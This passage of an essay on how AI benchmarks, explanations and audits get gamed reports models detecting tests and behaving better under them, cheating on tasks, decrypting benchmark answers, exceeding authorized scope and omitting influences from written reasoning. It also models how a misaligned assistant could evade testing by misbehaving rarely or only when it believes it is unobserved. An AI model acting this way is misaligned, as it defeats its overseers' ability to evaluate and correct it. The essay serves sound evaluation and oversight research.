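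The best of several scores is partly luck, even if the versions tested are identical. Suppose 27 identical versions have a true score of 1200, and the scores estimated from votes have a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 will then average about 1220. To check the effect on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

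LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' scores differ only by noise, since their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a developer who can choose the highest of several scores benefits from noise. LMArena's better argument is that this boost shrinks as people vote on the released model. It estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger boosts, but LMArena points out that their size depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. LMArena also denies favoring anyone, since any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

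People still disagree about whether a score boost that isn't due to luck is a real improvement. LMArena thinks it must be, and considers it a good thing if the site helps developers find their best model. But a version can be better at pleasing the site's voters without being better at much else. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place in a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users could get. Users would not have learned much about their version from more votes on the one Meta submitted.

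LMArena first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison answered that this ignores the cherry-picking, because companies can submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best. LMArena has since said that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently.

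Developers can also train on the prompts that the site sends to their models. Some of these prompts recur, and 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data, then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard. This test uses a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, and another AI model picks the winner. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

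| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not improve. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the leaderboard. The flat MMLU score also doesn't rule out a real improvement, because learning to explain things more clearly wouldn't raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test.

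### Safety scores that follow general ability

A developer doesn't need to tune anything if its safety score rises whenever its models become more capable. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to combine each model's 12 results into the single score that best separated the models. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation among them.

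They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by that score. A correlation of 100 percent means an identical order, 0 means no relation and −100 percent means the reverse order. Benchmarks of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so a safety benchmark near that level added little. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 percent as low. In the results selected here, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

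| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender and race | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around refusals | −31% |
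| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly track general ability. The main exceptions were tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks. More capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

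The scoring formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the squared-gap measure that Chou and colleagues used for accuracy. Suppose model A is right 95 percent of the time but always claims 90 percent confidence, while model B is right 60 percent of the time and always claims 60 percent. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but A gets the better Brier score (0.05 versus 0.24, where lower is better) because it is more accurate. In the study, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1 percent for a measure that isolates calibration error.

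A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because more capable models may really repeat fewer falsehoods. But a developer would have earned the higher score anyway by training a larger model, so the score is poor evidence of work on safety. The score can also hide a growing danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of a safety benchmark that may rate GPT-5 below the much older GPT-2 because GPT-2 is unable to help design a weapon.

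*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its results for up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 complicate the earlier finding. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model sorts records of agents' actions into safe and unsafe. Overall accuracy, with both groups weighted equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but scores for recognizing the safe records had a correlation of only 0.16. Whether R-Judge tracks general ability therefore depends on which score a developer reports.

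R-Judge's headline score is also easy to game. It rewards a model for catching unsafe records but gives no direct credit for recognizing safe ones. Just over half of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

A developer could also choose the benchmark that suits its model. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B did best on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last at recognizing R-Judge's safe records, getting 4 percent right. The AgentHarm score doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts, so a model that tries harmful tasks and fails can look safe.

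Wang and colleagues' results give a reason to be careful with all such correlations. Across seven models, two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a strong trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their exact percentages might also change with a different selection.

### Meta's Ad Library in Japan

A company can change what an examiner sees without changing how its product works. Meta's Ad Library is a public database where anyone can search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 a flood of scam advertisements upset Japanese regulators, and Meta feared they would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Internal documents described in a Reuters investigation (republished in Carrier Management, 2025) show that Meta had noticed regulators using library searches as a "simple test" of how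 well it was fighting scams.

Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan most often searched for to find scam advertisements. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent from the library and Meta's platforms. The aim, according to one document, was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months the searches turned up fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator publicly praised the decline, and Japan did not require verification. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States and Europe.

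Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called it disingenuous to suggest that removing scam ads from the library was misleading, because Meta removed them from its platforms too. He said fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams on the platform, and that users' reports of scams had fallen by half over the past year.

Both accounts can be true. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements, and the regulators' favorite searches find 500 of them. If the company deletes those 500, the platform has 5 percent fewer scams, but the regulators see a fall of 100 percent. Their searches were a rough sample of the whole platform until Meta learned which searches they used. The halving of users' scam reports is better evidence for Meta because its staff couldn't choose which scams users would report, although the figure is Meta's own.

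A test can also mislead if it covers only one country. When Taiwan made Meta verify advertisers, Meta's own tests found that scam ads fell there, but its system showed many of the blocked ads more often in other countries. A regulator who measured only Taiwan would have counted the whole fall as progress.

An AI developer could copy the Japanese tactic with little effort. If it can tell which account belongs to an auditor, it can read the auditor's prompts and fix only the model's answers to those prompts.

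### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that could do this, but the ability can also develop without anyone planning it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with simulated organisms that copied themselves and evolved. To remove fast copiers, the researchers checked copying speed at certain points, but the organisms evolved to copy slowly during the checks and fast the rest of the time. The organisms had no thoughts or plans. They evolved this way because the checks removed every organism that copied fast during them.

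In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well language models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The team scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

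Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. They also found that such scores are easy to distort. Models rated real transcripts written by Claude models as less test-like than those written by other models, which can change the ranking. The scores measure only whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or acts on it.

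Developers now cover some of this in system cards, the safety reports they publish with their models. In automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and judged that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), reports these figures and criticizes the card for giving little idea whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported only "modest behavioral effects". It also found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always mention its awareness, so an auditor who relies on a model's written reasoning will undercount test awareness.

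In an independent test described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

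Models can also behave worse in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. This may explain the change in Fable 5.2, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

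Test awareness can distort scores for ability too. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure facts online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized the test and decrypted its answers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

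Anthropic chose not to report the full results of tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail or murder in its Claude Haiku 4.5 system card (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behavior there to represent what it would do in a real situation.

### How much a passed test proves

Kovařík and colleagues argue that auditors should treat a test as a game against a subject that may adapt to it. The argument applies to any model that behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, even if it is not conscious and has no real desires.

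In one example, a company runs an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it never fails, uses it 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it favors slipping security holes into the code. How much a perfect test record should reassure the company depends on what a misaligned assistant can do.

| A misaligned assistant... | Its chance of passing | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
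|---|---|---|
| misbehaves at random 1% of the time | 0.004% | Less than 1 in 20,000 |
| can't recognize tests but chooses how often to misbehave | 37% | 27% |
| recognizes every test | 100% | 50% |

In the last case, the company has learned nothing, and even a small chance of that case matters a lot. If the company were certain that a misaligned assistant would misbehave at random, the chance that an assistant with a perfect record is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. Suppose instead that the company is 90 percent sure of this, but allows a 10 percent chance that a misaligned assistant would recognize every test. The chance is then about 1 in 11, and a million more tests would hardly change it.

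The middle row shows what realistic tests can achieve. If the assistant misbehaves with probability p each time, and gains only from misbehaving in real use, its expected gain is

(1 − p)<sup>1000</sup> × 10,000p

The assistant's chance of passing multiplied by how often it will misbehave afterward is largest when p is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the tests catch the assistant 63 percent of the time, and if it passes, it plants about ten security holes in 10,000 uses. The tests therefore limit the harm even when they fail to detect the problem. If the assistant gained even a thousandth as much from good behavior in use as from bad, its best choice would be never to misbehave.

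A more realistic assistant would sometimes see evidence of whether it is being tested. If real use often contains something a test can't imitate, such as a bank payment that actually clears, the assistant can behave well until it sees that evidence, and so pass any number of tests. If tests are often recognizable but real use looks ordinary, the assistant will take an ordinary-looking task as a sign that it is in real use. It may then misbehave on one of the more convincing tests, so running more of them can help. No test can catch harm that the evaluator doesn't recognize, such as a security hole that looks like an honest mistake.

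Kovařík and colleagues describe their models as basic illustrations and discuss several objections. Some people would wait for more evidence that AI systems scheme, but a successful schemer might leave none, and defenses take time to build. Others expect that developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or to detect scheming by inspecting a model's internal workings. Kovařík and colleagues reply that this is speculation about future methods, and that a model might also learn to defeat such inspections. Conversely, some object that testing will fail against far more capable systems whatever anyone does, so better tests only create false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for this far from conclusive.

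They conclude that unless there is compelling evidence that a system can't adapt to its tests, evaluators should design tests that would still work if it did. I think the findings about current models are strong enough to justify requiring this of anyone issuing a certificate, though they don't show that any of these models is pursuing a long-term plan.

### Telling preparation from improvement

Preparing for a test often makes a product better. Meta did delete real scams, and a developer that trains its model to refuse a published list of dangerous requests may teach it to refuse other dangerous requests too. A rule against preparation would penalize this work along with the gaming, so it is more useful to check whether the gain persists on unseen tests and in ordinary use.

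Suppose training raises a model's refusal rate on a published list of requests from 60 to 90 percent. The auditor writes new requests of the same kind and tries them on the model from before and after the training. If refusals of the new requests rise from 60 to 87 percent, 27 of the 30 points have carried over, and most of the improvement was real. If they rise only to 63 percent, the model has mostly learned the list. The auditor needs to test the older version too, because the new requests may be harder or easier than the published ones.

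OpenAI did something similar when GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have been exposed to the older flaws before, so OpenAI built a new version of the test for June to August 2026.

A perfect safety score calls for the same caution. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task would exceed its authorized scope. OpenAI reports that an earlier model did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Even after 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 percent.

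New questions can't expose a model that recognizes tests in general, because a new test may still look like a test. The auditor has to compare the model's test results with its behavior in ordinary use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI says it is starting to track the gap between the two directly. An auditor could ask for a random sample of real tasks that involve the same kind of decision as the test. If a model exceeds its instructions in 1 percent of test runs but 4 percent of comparable real tasks, the certificate should report the 4 percent.

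## Explanations and reasoning that look transparent

An auditor who compares a model's test results with its everyday behavior learns what the model does, but not why. A company can offer an explanation, and many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Both can sound plausible without describing how the model reached its decision.

### Convincing accounts and accurate ones

An explanation of a decision is faithful if it reflects what caused the decision, and plausible if it convinces a reader. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that, for no good reason, lends mostly to one demographic group. When a rejected applicant asks why, the bank says she would have received the loan if her income had been twice as high.

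The reply can even be true. Suppose the bank gives one point for every $1,000 of income, adds 50 points for members of its favored group, and lends to anyone with at least 100. An applicant from outside the group who earns $50,000 scores 50. She would have qualified by earning twice as much or by belonging to the group, but the bank mentions only her income. She will probably believe this explanation, because banks normally consider income and she has no way to know that a member of the favored group with the same salary got the loan.

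A faithful account can also fail to convince anyone. A printout of every calculation inside a large model would be complete, but nobody could follow it.

### Fairwashing

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced its title term for promoting the false perception that a company's model is fair. A company that fairwashes keeps its unfair model and picks a convenient explanation of it, whereas the lender in Chou and colleagues' example picked a convenient model. The explanation is a second, simpler model that makes mostly the same decisions. In the experiments, it was a short list of if-then rules. Aïvodji and colleagues saw a legal loophole, because European data protection law called for explanations of important automated decisions without specifying what made an explanation valid.

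They used two measures. Fidelity is the share of people for whom the explanation gives the same decision as the real model. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favorable decisions:

|P(favorable | group A) − P(favorable | group B)|

In the 1994 US census data, the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the groups were men and women. In the data on offenders in Florida, the model predicted whether they would reoffend within two years, and the groups were white and black people. The table shows the most faithful explanation that at least halved the apparent unfairness.

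| Dataset | Unfairness of the real model | Unfairness of the explanation | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The reoffending explanation disagreed with the real model about one person in four, so a careful auditor might have rejected it. The census explanation would have been much harder to dismiss. An automated auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important attribute in the real model but the least important in the explanation.

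High fidelity offers little protection against explanations that hide a gap between groups, because a small number of decisions can create a large gap. Suppose a model approves 150 of 500 men and 85 of 500 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. An explanation that rejects 33 of the approved men and approves 32 more women shows 117 approvals in each group. It has no gap, yet it matches the model's decisions for 93.5 percent of people.

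Misleading explanations are even easier to produce for single decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected and who had reason to suspect unfair treatment, because the model favored men among people similar to them. For each woman, they found a list of rules that also rejected her but showed no unfairness among people similar to her.

The explanations in the 2019 experiments fitted new people slightly less well, which might have helped an auditor spot them. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, showed that such explanations can carry over to later decisions and to other models, so they expect detection to be difficult. They propose calculating the range of unfairness among all the explanations with high fidelity. If equally faithful explanations show gaps anywhere from 0 to 0.15, the one the company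 chose is almost no evidence of whether the model is fair.

An auditor with access to the real model's decisions can avoid the problem by counting approvals in each group, but a rejected applicant has only the explanation.

### What written reasoning leaves out

A language model's chain of thought is the text it produces while working toward an answer. An auditor can search this text for signs of cheating or bias. However, the text can give a reason other than the one that led to the answer, even though it looks like a record of the model's thinking.

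*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models for contradictory answers. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again to the reverse question, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be what determined the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better than other models, but their reasoning was still not entirely faithful.

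Other researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that the reasoning models they tested usually left it out.

Newer models seem to do better, though they vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and found that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of the cases where it had influenced them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The rates also depended on the scoring method, so a developer could choose a method that makes its model look better.

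Suppose a hint sways 200 of a model's 1,000 answers. If the model mentions the hint at the average rate, an auditor who counts mentions will find about 139 of those 200 answers. For the model that mentions hints least often, the auditor will find 79 and conclude that the hint had less than half the influence it did. An auditor could correct for a known rate, but a rate measured with planted hints may not apply to other influences, especially ones the model has learned not to mention.

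An auditor can also test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes an earlier study in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after someone corrupts a crucial step, the model probably didn't depend on that step.

Most outsiders can't run these tests on the leading commercial models because they never see the reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) excludes the GPT, Claude and Gemini models because the companies give outside programmers only summaries of the reasoning. These summaries can misrepresent the reasoning, which can itself misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

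Reading the full text may also become less useful. On December 3, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, that it was increasingly concerned that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The March results in *Lie to Me* may therefore be too optimistic about the most capable models of December.

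Training a model by rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable can change the reasoning without changing the model's behavior, so it may not fix these problems.

### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

For some tasks, it doesn't matter whether the reasoning is faithful. If every step of a mathematical proof is correct, the result holds however the author found it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to write solutions of this kind in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They use "legibility" to mean that a reader can easily check whether an answer is right, which is narrower than what an auditor would mean by it.

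Researchers at OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A model trained with roughly a thousand times as much computing power, the prover, wrote the solutions. The researchers sometimes told the prover to be helpful and rewarded correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and sometimes told it to be sneaky and rewarded wrong solutions that did so. They then trained a new verifier on the tricks the prover had discovered, and repeated the cycle.

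Finally, they gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors' accuracy on the helpful solutions improved over the rounds. Their accuracy on the sneaky ones fell, although that result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging solutions produced after less training. The checkable solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, but the model that wrote them gained only half as much accuracy as the one trained for correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and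 Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60 percent for the checkable model and 80 percent for the other.

In another variant, a small-scale version of certification gaming, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. The prover learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes, and they stopped each round when fewer than 20 percent of the prover's answers were correct. Repeated rounds generally made the verifiers harder to fool, but human judges showed no significant improvement, again in a flawed pilot study. The method that worked depended on knowing the true answers, and an auditor judging whether a model is safe usually doesn't know them.

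Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the loss of accuracy because their model had to solve the problem and explain its solution in the same text. They suggested leaving the model's reasoning alone and training a second model to turn it into a readable proof, partly because pressure on the reasoning itself might encourage a model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee tried this with small models. Their solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right, and a separate translator that rewrote its solutions got 56.9 percent. Their version of the older method got 22.3 percent, which they note may be partly because it had to write its proof without reasoning first. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

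Their translator counts as "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, even if it changes the solver's reasons. It kept the answer 99.8 percent of the time. That standard is acceptable in arithmetic, where a reader can check each step. But if a bank used a translator to explain why it refused a loan, the explanation could report the decision correctly and make up the reason, much like fairwashing.

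Without special training, capable models don't reliably write reasoning that weaker ones can use. Roytburg and colleagues collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models and gave weaker models progressively longer portions to see when they could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to be less helpful to the weaker ones, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last in helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the most helpful and had the third-highest accuracy, so a developer doesn't always have to choose between accuracy and helpfulness.

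### Certifying a readable design

Explanations generated after a decision are open to manipulation because they are separate from the model that made it. A company could instead use a model that people can read directly. If a bank makes its decisions with ten published rules, those rules explain the decisions because they produce them. An auditor could certify this fairly easily, provided the bank can prove that it doesn't use a different model.

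Partly readable designs are harder to certify. Suppose a neural network rates job applicants from 0 to 10 on skill, experience and reliability, and a published formula adds up the ratings, counting reliability double. Anyone can read the formula, but nobody can see how the network rates reliability. It may have learned to mark down people who took time off to raise children, and that bias would then be included in the total as part of the reliability rating. A certificate that called the whole system "interpretable by design" would be accurate only for the formula.

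An auditor could test the hidden part by changing one detail of an application, such as a two-year career break, and checking which ratings change. The certificate should also specify where the readable part begins and ends, and whether information can affect the decision without passing through it.

Today's large language models are not readable in this sense, so researchers build tools to interpret them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, from Anthropic. One part turns a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. Another part tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both parts for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the numbers.

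However, the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, so the two parts could in principle settle on wording that works between them but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative over training. They also used the tool in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and corroborated the findings with other methods. Those findings included cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

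Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey reports in the December 3 update that the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The team has also shifted its focus from fully explaining how models work to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). If the developers' own specialists can't fully explain these models, an auditor has no basis for certifying that anyone can.

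### The case for certifying legibility anyway

A narrower certificate could still be worth having, because internal evidence sometimes reveals problems that behavioral tests miss. Nanda and colleagues recount that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a misalignment rate of 0 percent on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

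A clean result from an interpretability tool is much weaker evidence than a flag. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda's view that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". Suppose 10 percent of models have a hidden flaw, and a tool flags half of the flawed models and 2 percent of the sound ones. A flagged model has about a 74 percent chance of being flawed. An unflagged model still has about a 5 percent chance, down from 10. The tool therefore gives an auditor a stronger reason to refuse a certificate than to grant one. If the developer has also trained the model until the tool stopped flagging it, a clean result may be no evidence at all that the model is sound.

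Written reasoning can be useful in a similar way. An explicit plan to cheat deserves investigation even if the model often leaves such plans out. An auditor can also test a stated reason. If a bank says income decided a case, the auditor can change the income, then the demographic group, and compare the results.

An auditor could certify specific, measured facts about legibility, such as how often a model's reasoning acknowledged planted hints, how the auditor scored it, and whether the developer had trained the model on how its reasoning looked. The auditor would report these facts alongside behavioral tests and incident records, and would treat none of them as proof of safety. The auditor should also keep the hints secret so that developers can't train for them.

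## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit

An auditor who keeps test questions secret and reports every limit of an audit will sometimes give a client bad news. In most audit markets, the client selects the auditor, negotiates the scope, controls access to records, pays the bill and may hire the same firm again. Each of these powers can lead to a milder report, even if every sentence in it is true.

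### How a report becomes milder

Competent auditors disagree about how bad a problem must be before they call it material. Suppose a developer skipped 7 of the 100 safety tests it had promised to run, and five audit firms set their thresholds for a material lapse at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 skipped tests. Three firms would report the lapse and two wouldn't. A developer that has read the firms' earlier reports can hire one of the two and get a clean report that its auditor believes. If other developers choose in the same way, the stricter firms lose business, and the typical audit becomes more lenient even though no firm has changed its standard.

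Limits on scope and access affect what the auditor finds. Suppose three serious incidents fall at random in a year of logs, and the contract gives the auditor time to read only one month of them. The auditor will miss all three incidents about 77 percent of the time, and can then truthfully write that the logs it examined contained no serious incidents.

The developer can also influence which findings are published and how they are worded. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and that the public rarely sees the contracts. A developer that commissions three assessments may be free to publish only the most favorable one. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have a chance to correct factual errors before publication. This is fair, but a developer can also use that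 chance to argue that a "serious weakness" is really an "area for improvement".

An auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to accept that edit. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but a client can still reward a mild report by offering the same fee again next year. Even an evaluator that charges nothing may face some of this pressure if it needs the developer's permission to see records or publish, as METR did for its October review of Anthropic.

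### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much these incentives matter among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study hired private audit firms, which were supposed to visit in three seasons and measure air and water pollutants.

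The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information, although its rules looked strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of only about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around $800. For $480, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

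The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Random assignment put 233 of them under a reformed system and left 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which covered the work and a modest profit.
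- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors got about $700 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the most accurate half $1,050.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

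| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The colleges' measurements ruled out an innocent explanation for the cluster of results just below the limit, that plants were doing only as much cleaning as the law required. Under the usual system, the colleges found 59 percent of particle readings over the limit, whereas auditors had reported 7 percent. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were fabricating data, which is cruder than the softening described above but a response to the same incentives.

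The reform made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some false reporting continued, since the auditors' readings still clustered below the limit more than the colleges' did. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the reformed plants, so the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms. Changing who hired and checked these firms removed much of the error, whatever biases they had. This partly answers a psychological objection that Duflo and colleagues cite, that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

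The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than in the comparison group. The improvement came mainly from water pollutants and from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group influenced the average, and capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

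The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains this pattern. When it acted against a plant over ten times the limit, it warned of closure or ordered the plant's utilities cut off in more than 70 percent of cases. For plants just over the limit, it did so in less than 10 percent. A plant slightly above the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Accurate reports from AI auditors would likewise give developers little to fear if the agency receiving them seldom acted.

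The reformed plants received all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Pay for accuracy may have had its own effect, since reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants when that pay began. However, the researchers did not randomize that change separately, so something else could have caused the jump.

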